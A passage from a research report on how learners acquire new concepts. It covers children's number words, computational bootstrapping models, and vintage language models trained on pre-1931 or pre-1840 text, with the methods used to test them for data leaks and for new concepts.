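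Véronique Izard devised a task using finger puppets and a toy tree with six branches. Children just under three placed five or six puppets on the tree, one to a branch, then put them in a box to sleep. The experimenter secretly made sure that the children could find only five when it was time to wake them. Children who had started with six searched longer for another puppet than those who had started with five. But they seem to have been tracking the individual puppets rather than how many there were, because they didn't expect six when a puppet joined five others in the box. They also still searched correctly if one puppet left the box and came back, but not if a different, identical-looking puppet replaced it. This is better evidence than the plateaus that the children lacked the concept of exact number, because the task doesn't depend on knowing what "six" means.

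Children can also pass Give-a-Number without understanding much about number. Carey and Barner report that about half of the children who have recently passed it can't say that adding one to a set of four makes five. In another study, four-year-olds shared 15 sweets equally among three recipients and counted one share but, unlike most five-year-olds, couldn't say how many sweets each of the other recipients had. Children show no sign of understanding that every number has a next one until about five and a half.

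In a further experiment, researchers trained 60 children who had passed Give-a-Number to pick the picture with "ten" animals from a pair. All of them learned to do this with the training pictures. When shown new animals in new arrangements, they chose correctly between ten and twenty only 52 per cent of the time, about what guessing would give.

These results count against the simplest version of Carey's story, in which a child of three and a half suddenly sees that the next number word means one more. Many children seem to learn a counting procedure first and then, over the next two years, find out what it accomplishes. Carey and Barner leave open whether passing the task marks an insight or mastery of another routine. The results are still consistent with the placeholder idea, since children learn the symbols before their meanings, but they learn the meanings more gradually than "leap"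 suggests.

### Heat, weight and density

Carey finds the same pattern in the history of science. A cup of boiling water has a higher temperature than a warm bath, but the bath can melt far more ice. The Florentine Experimenters, who studied heat in the seventeenth century, had a single concept, "degree of heat", where modern physics has heat and temperature. They couldn't state the difference between the cup and the bath by combining "degree of heat" with their other concepts, because their theory of how heat passes from a source to a recipient, unlike the later caloric theory, did not allow for two separate quantities.

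Children similarly have a single concept of heaviness that covers both weight and density. Carey describes children who are confident that a small piece of Styrofoam weighs nothing. Telling them that density is weight divided by volume doesn't help much at first. A child who understands division learns only that one thing equals a second divided by a third, so the formula is a placeholder structure, like the count list.

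Carol Smith designed a curriculum that gives the formula meaning. Pupils who think that a grain of rice weighs nothing have to explain why 50 grains weigh something. They weigh a fingerprint on a very sensitive balance. They also work with drawings of dots in boxes, where the number of boxes stands for volume, the number of dots for weight, and the number of dots per box for density. Eventually they can state a rule about which things float, which they could not express when they had only one concept of heaviness.

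To tell whether these pupils have changed their concepts or only corrected a false belief about Styrofoam, Carey asks whether the new belief can be expressed with the old concepts. Someone who learns that a whale is a mammal can express this with the concepts of whale and mammal she already had. In a conceptual change, several interdependent concepts change together, and at least one of the new ones has no equivalent in the old system. Children's answers should then change together too, and Carey reports that they do. Children who understand that numbers can be divided forever also understand that matter is continuous, while those who think whole numbers are the only numbers do not yet. But she admits that it is hard in general to distinguish a concept from beliefs about the thing, and that different kinds of concept will probably need different ways of doing so.

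### Does the leap presuppose the numbers?

Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield (2006), in *Giving the boot to the bootstrap*, dispute the final step, in which the child is supposed to infer that if a number word refers to sets of $n$ things, the next word refers to sets of $n + 1$. They argue that to consider this inference, she must already be able to represent "one more than $n$" for every $n$, which would mean she already has the whole numbers.

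They support this with a rival hypothesis that "one", "two" and "three" could belong to a system that starts again after ten, so that "eleven" means one and "twelve" means two. In a later paper, Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield (2008) imagine twins called Jan and Fran who can both recite up to "nine", know the first three meanings and make the same induction. Nothing the twins have learned determines what happens after "nine". This is the same problem as Goodman's riddle about "grue". At least one real child has insisted that numbers go up to "million and ninety-nine" and then return to zero. When the experimenter suggested a million one hundred, he answered that he wished there were such a number, but there wasn't.

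In *From numerical concepts to concepts of number*, Rips, Bloomfield and Asmuth (2008) go further and question whether infants' abilities with quantities lead to the whole numbers at all. Rips and Susan Hespos also raised a more general objection. They argued that if a child can get from an old conceptual system to a new one, some function must take the first to the second, so it must be possible to translate between them. Carey answers that translation means stating the new ideas in the old terms, as when an English speaker renders "Je suis heureux" as "I am happy". In bootstrapping, the learner uses the old system to construct a new language, much as someone can use hand tools to build a machine that does what no hand tool can. This is a fair reply to the claim that every new system is translatable, but it doesn't explain how the child avoids a number system that starts again at ten.

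### Spelke's alternative

Spelke agrees with Carey that children learn the whole numbers, but doesn't think they do so by counting. She thinks children combine two things they already have as infants, rough magnitudes and representations of objects as members of kinds. Learning a language lets them do this, through number words and the grammar of phrases like "three dogs". Every human group has a language, so if she is right, people should acquire number concepts even where nobody teaches them to count.

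Some of her evidence concerns the order of the number words. In Carey's account, a child has to notice that "three" comes just after "two", but people who learn a list by heart often can't use its order this way. Young schoolchildren adding two to five tend to start counting from one rather than from five. Some adults with brain injuries that damage their sense of magnitude recite the whole list to work out whether six is bigger than five. Some children also learn "five" before they understand counting, although five objects are more than most adults can track at once.

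The most direct challenge comes from a study of Tsimane children in the Bolivian Amazon, who start learning to count, in Spanish, at very different ages. Julian Jara-Ettinger gave each of two cartoon characters eight pictures of cookies, then added, removed or swapped cookies and asked the children whether the characters still had the same number. Some children who had mastered counting failed, and some who hadn't mastered it succeeded. If both results hold, mastering counting is neither sufficient nor necessary for understanding that one more cookie changes the number.

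Carey had answered an earlier version of Spelke's proposal in 2011. She asked why people without a count list or a tally system, such as the Pirahã of Brazil, don't represent large numbers exactly if no count list is needed. Spelke notes that other researchers dispute the reports about the Pirahã. Carey also conceded that she had underestimated what children know before they understand counting, since some already realise that words later in the count list mean larger sets. The Tsimane results weaken her claim about counting more than her claim about symbols, because the children who knew more number words still made fewer mistakes.

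In this report's terms, Spelke's view implies that the concept of seven is constructible for anyone who has learned a language, while Carey's implies that it is absent until the child builds it.

### A program that learns to count

Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2012), in *Bootstrapping in a language of thought*, made the dispute more precise by writing a computer model of the learner. Each hypothesis in the model is a small program that takes a set of objects and returns a number word. The model builds these programs from a fixed list of primitive operations:

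- tests for whether a set has exactly one, two or three members;
- operations that combine sets, pick out a member or remove members;
- the logical operations "and", "or", "not" and "if";
- operations that find the next or previous word in the count list and check whether two words are the same;
- recursion, which lets a program call itself.

One of the programs it can build counts correctly:

$$\text{word}(S)=\begin{cases}\text{"one"} & \text{if } S \text{ has one member}\\ \text{next}(\text{word}(S \setminus \{x\})) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

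where $x$ is any member of $S$. Given three fish, the program sets aside one and then another, labels the last fish "one", and moves forward a word for each fish it set aside, which brings it to "three".

The model scores each program $H$ by Bayes' rule, $P(H \mid D) \propto P(D \mid H)\,P(H)$, where $D$ is the data, a series of number words each paired with a set. The prior $P(H)$ favours short programs and heavily penalises recursion. In the main version, with ten number words, a program gives the word in the data a probability of 0.775 if it predicts that word, 0.1 if it makes no prediction, and 0.025 if it predicts a different word. A wrong guess therefore lowers a program's score more than no guess does, so the model, like children, goes a long time without assigning a meaning to "six".

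The change to counting is sudden because the evidence for it multiplies. Each correct use of "five" favours the counting program over one that stops at "three" by a factor of 7.75. Thirteen such uses outweigh the penalty on recursion, a factor of $e^{25}$, or about 72 billion (ignoring errors in the data and differences in the programs' length). When number words were as frequent as they are in speech to young children, the model passed through the one-, two- and three-knower stages in order. After 200 examples, it favoured the counting program over every rival.

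The model also partly answers Rips and colleagues. It can build a program that starts again after five, and it learned that program when sets of six came with the word "one". That program is longer than the one for ordinary counting and fits ordinary data worse. But this result depends on the model's primitives, none of which makes such loops easy to build. Piantadosi and colleagues say that they would have to change the primitives if young children found such loops easy. They also don't explain how a child learns that the list of number words never returns to the beginning, as the boy who stopped at a million and ninety-nine thought it did.

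The model supports Carey's claim that a learner can reorganise what it knows into a system that works quite differently, but not her claim that learning can increase expressive power, because the model's primitives could already express the counting program before it received any data. Piantadosi and colleagues acknowledge this and say the novelty lies in new combinations of old primitives. Fodor argued in 1975 that nobody can learn a new basic concept, but his argument allowed this kind of learning. The model shows that its primitives are enough to express the counting program, but it can't show that children start out with them.

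A later paper, *Cognitive Primitives and Bayesian Number Word Learning*, varied the model's primitives and the word frequencies. It found that the model learned the whole numbers by passing through the stages seen in children only under very restricted choices of both.

In *One is a dot, two is a pair, three is a trend*, Das, Cheyette and colleagues object that the 2012 model had all the primitives it needed from the start. Their model begins with the two infant systems and a list of number words that have no meanings yet. At the three-knower stage, the steps from "one" to "two" and from "two" to "three" each add one object, and storing that pattern once takes less memory than storing three separate meanings. To extend the pattern past four, the model has to treat the words themselves as quantities, so that "five" is one more than "four".

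The older model predicts that further practice with small numbers won't help a three-knower, who already knows what those words mean. Das and colleagues' analogy-based model predicts that such practice will speed up the change, and they cite a 2020 experiment in which it did. This result favours Carey's account of how the change happens. It is weaker evidence about where the new concept comes from, because the analogy-based model chose among 75 candidate systems that the researchers had specified in advance, including the finished number system.

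### Applying the procedure to a machine

Carey's method of argument applies to a trained model better than her conclusions about children do. She describes the learner's concepts before and after the change, shows that the earlier ones can't express the later ones, and names the mechanism that produced the change.

For the model of 1930, a description before the lessons would cover how it handles permission, deception and rights over one's body. As with Izard's puppets, some of the tests should avoid the term in question, so that a missing word isn't mistaken for a missing concept. The description after the lessons needs more than the cases used in them, because a model that has learned to check for a signature and an explanation may be like the child who can hand over five fish but doesn't know what four and one make. A better test would use a question whose answer follows from the concept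 but wasn't taught, such as whether a patient's consent to one operation covers another that the surgeon decides on halfway through.

The third step will usually be the hardest. With number, there is a clear reason why rough magnitudes can't yield "one more", however precise they become. Nobody has a comparable argument that agreement, honesty and bodily right can't together yield informed consent. Whether a set of concepts is enough to build a new one also depends heavily on what the learner can combine them with, as the dispute over Piantadosi's primitives shows. If a developer can't show that the model's existing concepts were insufficient, it is safer to conclude that the model could have built the new concept from them.

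The cause of a conceptual change is easier to test in AI models than in children. Piantadosi and colleagues point out that withholding larger number words from three-knowers would show whether analogy or accumulating evidence drives the change, but might be unethical. A developer can train copies of the same model with and without a particular set of lessons and see which acquire the concept.

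## Making sure the concept was absent before training

Comparing copies of a model trained with and without a set of lessons shows what the lessons changed. It doesn't show that they taught a new concept, because they may only have led the model to use one it already had. To rule that out, a developer needs to know that the concept was absent before the lessons began.

### Why a wrong answer is weak evidence

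Questioning a model before training may not show whether it lacks the concept, because a model with a latent concept can score as badly as a model without it.

Results from Talkie-1930, the vintage model with a cutoff of 1930, give an idea of how serious this problem is. In a test that *A Language Model from 1913* describes, several vintage models had to explain historical events and give the year of each. Before any post-training, Talkie got 2.9 per cent of 719 pre-cutoff events right. After post-training as a conversation partner, it got 34.5 per cent right, a rise from about 21 events to about 248. The post-training wasn't a history course, so the base model had probably stored most of those facts already. If it had stored all of them, it gave a wrong answer to about 92 per cent of the questions it had the knowledge to answer. A wrong answer from it then hardly changes the odds that the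 knowledge was absent:

$$\frac{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{absent})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{latent})}\approx\frac{1}{1-2.9/34.5}\approx 1.09$$

These were facts and not concepts, but anyone who questioned the base model about informed consent would have the same difficulty.

The style of a question can also affect a model's score. The same researchers removed the modern topics from a test of everyday common sense and rewrote the rest in older English prose. Both versions required much the same knowledge, but the score of their own 1913 model, TypewriterLM, rose from 36.2 to 40.0 per cent, while that of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66.2 to 54.0 per cent. A 1930 model should therefore be asked about consent in the language of its time.

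A model may also answer wrongly because the prompt tells it to. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, told modern models to answer as if they knew nothing after a certain date. One test used 900 events that Llama-3.3-70B could date correctly, and set the pretended cutoff in the year of the event or up to nine years earlier. With a plain instruction, the model denied that the event had ever happened 72 per cent of the time.

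Such instructions can't replace actual absence of the concept, because they often fail when the later knowledge matters only indirectly. When an answer depended on the consequences of an event after the cutoff, GPT-4o chose the answer that fitted the cutoff about half the time. When told to think step by step, it did so a quarter of the time, perhaps because the reasoning brought up the facts it was supposed to ignore.

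### Inventing a concept or filtering one out

One way to make sure a concept was absent is to invent one that nobody has written about. *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (2026) does this with properties of whole numbers. For example, the "vantril" of a number is how many different digits it contains, so the vantril of 1,223 is three. After fine-tuning on very little data, the more capable models could write code for each invented property in multiple programming languages that were absent from the fine-tuning data.

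The word "vantril" was new to these models, but they could build the concept from "different", "digit" and "how many", which they already had. Most invented concepts have this weakness because a researcher has to specify them precisely enough to grade the answers, and the easiest way is to define them in terms the model already understands. Inventing a group of terms that explain one another, as "mass" and "momentum" do, might avoid this, but someone would still have to show that existing terms couldn't define the new ones.

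Another way is to remove everything that expresses the concept from modern text and pretrain a new model on the rest. This keeps the size and quality of modern data, but the filter has to recognise the concept in all its forms. A search for "informed consent" would miss Carroll Wilson's rule of April 1947, which set out the idea without using the phrase. A broader filter might remove so much about patients and doctors that the model also lacked the concepts it needed to learn the new one. For most commercial models, outsiders can't check whether the concept was absent from the training data. Mossel, in *The Refutability Gap*, argues that nobody can verify that a model's finding is new when its training data are secret and impossible to search.

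### Stopping the text at a date

If developers train a model only on text from before a cutoff date, they can exclude later concepts without having to recognise them. They only need to know when each text was written. The largest attempt so far is talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026, *Introducing talkie*) trained it on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law. They also trained a twin with the same architecture and amount of computation on FineWeb, a collection of modern web text. If the twin also fails a test, the test may be too hard for a model of that size.

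Talkie did worse than its twin on average, but about as well on basic language understanding and numeracy. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. Levine and colleagues suspect that poor scans explain part of the remaining gap. In their experiments, models trained on text from conventional scanning software learned 30 per cent as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same pages. Simple cleaning of the scanned text raised this to 70 per cent. Talkie may therefore lack some concepts that people in 1930 had and wrote about.

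Talkie's developers found that it was contaminated, although they call vintage models "contamination-free by construction". They had filtered the documents with a program that looked for anachronistic phrases, but an earlier version with 7 billion parameters still learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal. The 13-billion version also learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Material from these years is worrying for informed consent, because Wilson's letters date from 1947.

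#### Testing for leaks

*A Language Model from 1913* describes two tests for such leaks, using 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. One measures how surprising a model finds the description of an event, in bits per byte:

$$\text{surprise} = -\frac{1}{n}\log_2 p(\text{description})$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the description and $n$ is its length in bytes. For vintage models, average surprise began to rise around the cutoff and stayed higher afterwards, while for a modern model it stayed roughly flat. Levine and colleagues found a similar rise for Talkie using nearly 5,000 event descriptions from the *New York Times*. This is good evidence that a cutoff mostly worked, but an average over hundreds of events can't reveal a leak about one of them.

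The other test asks models to explain each event. The table shows the share of events they gave correct information about, whether or not they got the year right. Besides Talkie and TypewriterLM, it includes GPT-1900 and TimeCapsule, whose training texts stop at 1900 and 1875.

| Model | Parameters | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie-1930, base | 13 billion | 8.8% | 0.3% |
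| Talkie-1930, post-trained | 13 billion | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, base | 7.2 billion | 6.1% | 0.4% |
| TypewriterLM, post-trained (larger set) | 7.2 billion | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900, post-trained | 3.3 billion | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| TimeCapsule | 1.2 billion | 0.5% | 0.0% |

TimeCapsule's perfect score on later events means very little, because it could explain almost nothing from its own period either. A leak test therefore needs a control. Before concluding that a model with a 1930 cutoff lacks the concept of informed consent, a developer should check that it can answer equally difficult questions about a concept it ought to have, such as fraud.

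The researchers traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to journals and other series that the library catalogue had dated by their first volume. Law reports and medical journals are also long-running series, so a 1957 volume of court reports containing the Salgo judgment could enter the corpus if the catalogue gave it the date of a first volume from before 1930.

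#### Leaks through post-training

After post-training, Talkie's leaks rose from about three events to about nine. Post-training may have brought out knowledge that had already leaked into the base model, or it may have added some, because modern models took part in it. Levine and colleagues first fine-tuned Talkie on old etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and similar books. They then used reinforcement learning, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 grading Talkie's responses, and finally trained it on conversations between it and Claude Opus 4.6. After reinforcement learning, the 7-billion-parameter version wrote in numbered lists like those on modern websites. Grading that can pass on a modern layout can also pass on modern views about how doctors should treat patients.

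TypewriterLM's developers were stricter. Every response in its fine-tuning data used only words from a passage written before 1914, plus common function words such as "the". This keeps out new words but may not keep out new ideas, because old words can be combined to express them, as in "informed consent". *A Language Model from 1913* concedes that any modern social values that leaked in would be hard to detect.

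#### A Chinese model with a cutoff of 1840

Collections of classical Chinese books carry no publication dates, so Liu (2026), in *Lüshi-1840*, initially dated each book by the first dynasty name in its opening lines. This method mistook the surname of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, for the sixth-century Liang dynasty. The training data was supposed to contain nothing from after 1840, but when Liu prompted the resulting model with the list of emperors' reign names up to that year, its most probable continuation was the name of the reign that began in 1851.

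Liu then had a modern language model date the books from their titles, categories and opening characters, and deleted paragraphs that contained telltale names. A search for those same names found almost nothing, which showed only that the deletion had worked. A search for markers the filter had not used found at least four books that appear to date from after 1840, and a medical classic with 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor.

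None of the tests on the finished model revealed the late material that Liu already knew was in the corpus. Liu measured the model's surprise at historical annals, relative to a modern model's surprise at the same text. Despite the late material in the corpus, this relative surprise was 38 per cent higher for events after 1840 than for events up to 1820, a difference that modern models didn't show. Because such tests can miss late material, any claim that a concept was absent also requires a search of the training text, and the search should use different markers from the filter.

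Liu also trained small models on corpora with different cutoffs. Adding later court records reduced the rise in relative surprise from 33 to 16 per cent. A developer could borrow this design by adding a few passages about informed consent to one copy's corpus, then checking whether that copy's test results differ from the others'. If they don't, finding no sign of the concept in the original model is only weak evidence that it was absent.

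Lüshi-1840 dates from October 2026 and has just under a billion parameters. Levine and colleagues had hoped to release a GPT-3-level model in the summer, but Liu's survey of vintage models includes none larger than Talkie.

### Talkie and Python

Levine and colleagues used Talkie and smaller vintage models to see whether a model with no knowledge of digital computers could learn to program in Python. Each prompt contained a few Python functions as worked examples, followed by a new problem from HumanEval, a standard programming test. The measure was pass@100, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in 100 attempts. This is generous. If each attempt has an independent chance $p$ of success, the chance of passing is

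$$1-(1-p)^{100}$$

so a model that succeeds once in a hundred tries on average will pass about 63 per cent of the time.

The vintage models improved slowly and steadily with size but did far worse than modern ones, which had seen code on the web. The vintage models' correct programs were all either simple one-liners, such as one that adds two inputs, or small edits to the examples in the prompt. In the most interesting case, the prompt contained a function that enciphers a text by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and Talkie produced the deciphering function by changing a plus sign to a minus.

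Levine and colleagues take this to suggest that Talkie understands inverse functions. It may, but people had been undoing ciphers for centuries before 1930, so this would be an old concept in a new notation. A model that copies the example with small random changes might also produce the right sign by chance at least once in 100 attempts. Problems whose inverse needs more than one changed character would be a better test. Because the model's weights stayed fixed, the experiment is evidence about what Talkie could construct from its existing concepts, but provides very little evidence about what further training could add.

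### New words read through old concepts

Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026), in *TIMECAPSULE*, trained a model, TimeCapsule, on mostly British texts from 1800 to 1875 and then prompted it with modern terms. It described an airplane as something that had been built only once in England and was useless in the open air. When prompted about the internet, it wrote about the sea. For "computer", it wrote that "the right lung is enlarged and hypertrophied".

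Grigorian and Yaghoobian explain the lung by how "computation" was used in 1875. They write that the word appeared mostly in life-insurance tables and medical statistics, so the model linked computers to calculation, calculation to death statistics, and those statistics to diseased lungs. If they are right, the model mapped the new word entirely onto old concepts, and nothing in its output showed that a concept was missing.

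However, they inferred this chain of associations from the output and did not trace it inside the model. TimeCapsule is a weak model with many medical books in its training data, and it might have written about lungs after any unfamiliar word. Prompting it many times with made-up words would show whether it does. The word "computer" also already existed in 1875, when it meant a person who does calculations.

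Liu gives a cleaner example, one of two selected from fourteen. A mid-nineteenth-century Chinese word for "train" literally means "fire-wheel carriage". Liu's first model, trained on a contaminated corpus, continued with "what is now called a train". The corrected model explained that the thing was "so named because it has the force of fire". That explanation comes from the parts of the word and is true, but it doesn't mention rails or passengers.

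A model trained only on text up to 1930 could do even better with "informed consent", because the name is nearly a definition. If asked what the term means, the model might reply that it is consent from someone who has received information, and an examiner might conclude that the model already had the concept. Tests that avoid the term would prevent this mistake too, as would giving the concept a meaningless name during the lessons.

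### Discovering relativity without a teacher

In all of these experiments, somebody supplies the new word or the worked examples. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a harder test without either. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) describes a version, which it dates to early 2026, in which an AI system gets all human knowledge from before 1911 and has to produce general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity, on its own.

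The choice of cutoff date matters because Einstein had the central idea of general relativity, the equivalence principle, in 1907 and published it before 1911. The principle is that nobody in a small closed room can tell the effects of gravity from those of acceleration. A model with a 1911 cutoff could have learned it from its training data, at least if the data included German physics journals, and would then mainly have to work out the mathematics. A 1900 cutoff is more demanding because it also removes special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905.

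*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) cites Machina Mirabilis as a recent attempt at this kind of test. Its creator, Michael Hla, trained GPT-1900, the 3.3-billion-parameter model in the table above, on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. The model produced parts of the modern ideas but tended to use classical terms, and Hla was doubtful about the results.

The preference for classical terms matters more than it may seem. Special relativity uses this formula for the time $t'$ that a moving observer measures:

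$$t' = \frac{t - \frac{v}{c^2}x}{\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}}$$

where $t$ and $x$ are the time and place of an event for an observer at rest, $v$ is the speed of the moving observer and $c$ is the speed of light. Earlier physicists already used the variable $t'$. According to Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, Poincaré and others called it a "fictitious time", while for Einstein it was simply time. A model could write down the correct formula and still have only the older concept of a single time for everyone. An examiner would have to ask what follows from the formula, such as whether two clocks that separate and meet again will agree.

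The hits are also hard to attribute to the old texts alone. *A Language Model from 1913* notes that GPT-1900's instruction tuning used responses that modern language models had written freely. Because those models were trained on texts about relativity, their responses may have taught GPT-1900 which questions to ask and what a good answer sounds like, even if they never mentioned relativity. Comparing the model before and after this tuning would help, but base models of this size answer questions so badly that the comparison might show nothing.

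#### Zahavy's argument

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that language models are structurally unable to make Einstein's leap, however much old physics they are trained on. He draws on the philosopher Charles Peirce, who divided inference into three kinds. Deduction applies a rule to a case. For example, if rain wets the street and it has rained, then the street is wet. Induction infers the rule from many wet and dry days. Abduction starts from a surprising observation and proposes an explanation, which may be a new rule.

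Zahavy first argues that Einstein can't have found general relativity by induction. Newton's theory fitted the observations almost perfectly. The one known anomaly was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers attributed to an undiscovered planet. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no error to reduce, so it would not have been driven to change its concepts of space and time.

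Deduction can't explain the discovery either, because it needs axioms to start from. Zahavy thinks a modern model could not come up with the equivalence principle, though it could plausibly derive the theory from Einstein's assumptions and might even identify the conflict between Maxwell's theory of light and Newton's absolute time. Einstein arrived at the principle by imagining how things would feel to someone in free fall, and Zahavy argues that a system trained only on text has no such experience to draw on. He proposes giving AI systems world models, which are simulated environments where they can act and see what happens.

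The argument about induction convincingly explains why more astronomical data wouldn't have helped. But a search can be driven by things other than prediction error on observations. If a model can spot the conflict between two theories, as Zahavy allows, developers could reward it for resolving the conflict. The argument about bodily experience is weaker. Einstein's thought experiment can be described in a few sentences of ordinary English, and books from before 1900 contain plenty about falling, lifting and weight. The fact that bodily experience helped Einstein doesn't show that every discoverer needs it.

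Abduction also covers both explaining something with existing concepts and forming a new concept to explain it. Inferring rain from a wet street takes no new concept. The equivalence principle probably didn't either, though it was hard to think of, since "gravity", "acceleration" and "can't tell apart" were all available in 1900. The idea that time itself differs between observers is a better candidate for a new concept, because Newton's physics assumes that time is the same for everyone. *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire* (Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann, 2026), which presents a test of abduction for language models, describes abduction as an ability that "remains poorly understood". A test in which the model already has words for the right explanation would measure only the first, easier kind of abduction.

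Zahavy designed his remedy for physics, but he thinks the leap is necessary in every field, so the mathematical discoveries AI systems made in 2026 are also relevant to his claim.

#### What small models can show

A failure by GPT-1900 is almost no evidence for or against Zahavy's claim. The model correctly explained only 13.5 per cent of the events from before its cutoff, and a model that weak would probably fail at relativity whether or not language models in general can make such leaps. Talkie is also too weak. In *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, its post-trained version appeared to struggle even with filling in blanks, a task on which recent reasoning models scored above 90 per cent.

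A clear success would be much more informative than a failure, since a single model that reached relativity from old text would refute the claim that language models can't do so. But the model would have to succeed without leaks or help from modern models, and the evidence would have to be more than a few lucky answers picked from many attempts. Examiners could estimate the role of luck by also counting how often the model proposes equally bold ideas that are false.

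Larger vintage models would also make failures more informative, but the amount of old text limits their size. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022 but far less capable than the best models of 2026. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* also suggests testing AI systems in artificial worlds with hidden laws, which would work with the strongest models available. But as with "vantril", a researcher who invents the laws will probably build them from concepts that modern models already have.

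Even if Zahavy is right about discovery, a model might still be able to learn a concept from a teacher. He accepts that a model could deduce the consequences of the equivalence principle once somebody supplied it. Developers who want a model to respect informed consent can likewise explain the concept to it and give it example cases.

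## Teaching a concept with words and examples

The simplest way to teach a model a concept is to explain it in the prompt, which changes none of the model's weights. A developer can also add a new word and train only its embedding, or train the whole model further on text about the concept. Methods that change more of the model could in principle teach it more, but they can also do more damage to what it has already learned.

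### Definitions and examples in the prompt

Some concepts are much easier to put into words than others. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, measured this for 1,270 concepts that people use to judge writing, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise. One model received a description of a concept and labelled texts "yes" or "no". A second model saw 30 of the labelled texts, but not the description, and wrote a rule that would produce the same labels. The first model then applied this rule to new texts, and the researchers compared the resulting labels, $m'$, with the labels it gave under the original description, $m$. The score was the mutual information between the two:

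$$I(m;m')=\sum_{m,m'} p(m,m')\,\log_2\frac{p(m,m')}{p(m)\,p(m')}$$

The score is zero if one set of labels doesn't help predict the other, and at most one bit for yes-or-no labels. Most scores were low. Llama-70B, one of the largest models in the study, averaged 0.043 bits on a sample of 449 concepts.

To see whether more capable models would do better, the researchers tested 14 models with between 1.2 and 73 billion parameters. Here they scored each model by how well its labels agreed with the consensus of the other models. They set the pass mark using rules that a program can check, such as whether a text contains a question mark. The concepts fell into three classes:

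- 321 had levelled off at or above the pass mark. Many of these concern a small stretch of text, such as a joke's setup and punchline.
- 884 were still improving with the most capable models. These more often concern a whole text, such as whether a story's invented world is coherent.
- 65 had levelled off below the pass mark. Spangher and colleagues call these "bounded".

Only about 15 of the 65 bounded concepts (23 per cent) depended on identity or social groups, but this was a higher share than among the other concepts (6 per cent). For example, a reader has to know someone's voice to judge how faithfully a parody captures it. The difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left the most capable model out of each curve.

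People do better on many of these concepts. The researchers found published studies of human agreement for 37 of the 65, and in 76 per cent of those, people agreed moderately or highly. In one study, for instance, annotators mostly agreed about whom a dark-humour meme was targeting. Most of the high figures come from trained coders who followed a codebook, so they show that people can learn to apply these concepts consistently, but not that people agree without training.

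Post-training hardly helped with the bounded concepts. Across seven pairs of base and post-trained models, the post-trained versions scored about 0.035 higher on the other two classes but only 0.008 higher on the bounded one, which is too small to distinguish from no effect. These models had gone through general post-training, which probably included little training on parody or comic personas, so we can't infer much from this result about what teaching a model one of these concepts directly would do.

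It is also unclear how many of the 65 concepts are really beyond the models. Spangher and colleagues found that other reasonable measures of capability put between 12 and 273 concepts in the bounded class. They also tested a much stronger model, GPT-5.6, which scored below the pass mark on all 65. But it also failed 64 of 65 comparison concepts from the easier classes, probably because the score rewards agreement with weaker models.

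The choice of texts also affected the scores. Most of the bounded concepts concern humour, and the researchers had tested those on short jokes from Reddit, which can't show a persona that a writer keeps up over many pieces. When they switched to longer published humour, one model's score on the bounded concepts rose by an average of 0.066 bits, while its score on the comparison concepts hardly changed. A developer could make the same mistake with informed consent by using case notes that record only whether the patient signed.

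A high score doesn't prove that either model has the right concept. If the first model labelled patients by whether they had signed a form, and the second worked out that rule, they would score perfectly without using the concept of informed consent. Spangher and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong rule can score well on their measure.

#### Definitions did more than examples

Examples added little. Giving the first model two positive and two negative examples along with the definition raised the score by 0.006 bits for two of the larger models and slightly lowered it for several smaller ones. Showing the second model 90 labelled texts instead of 30 didn't help either.

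How much explanation a model needs depends on what it already has. For the concept of concise wording, Llama-70B needed only the name, an 8-billion-parameter model also needed a definition, and a 3-billion-parameter model needed a further explanation of how concise wording works. All three then scored about 0.05 bits. This may be because the largest model already had the concept as a unit, while the smaller ones had to construct it. This is only one example, and its margins of error are wide.

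#### Unfamiliar physics

Models have more trouble with a concept when they must work it out themselves. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on imagined worlds with different physical laws. For each world, the models received 10 to 12 everyday observations. They had to propose rules that explained the observations, restate the rules precisely enough for someone else to use, and predict what would happen in new situations. They also had to avoid modern terms such as "acceleration" and "energy". Each model made five attempts per world, and an attempt passed only if it passed every required stage.

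In the first world, force is proportional to speed ($F = mv$) rather than to acceleration ($F = ma$), as it is in ordinary mechanics. A block moves at full speed as soon as someone pushes it and stops as soon as they let go. Six of the 15 attempts passed. Gemini used $F = ma$ instead in four of its five attempts. GPT-5.5 got the physics right every time but failed three times because its list of rules was repetitive or badly organised. Nine attempts would have passed if judged on the physics alone.

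The second world follows Aristotle's physics, in which heavier things fall faster and smoke rises because its natural place is up. Again, six attempts passed. Many of the failed attempts used ideas from later physics, sometimes in different words. For example, one avoided the forbidden word "density" but called some bodies "denser".

None of the 15 attempts passed in the third world, where everything measurable loses 1 per cent of its value each second. For example, a spring's swing with an initial amplitude of 10 centimetres shrinks to $10 \times 0.99^{100} \approx 3.7$ centimetres after 100 seconds. A cup's temperature and a top's spin fall at the same rate. Of 60 numerical predictions, 37 were right and the other 23 had the right direction but the wrong size.

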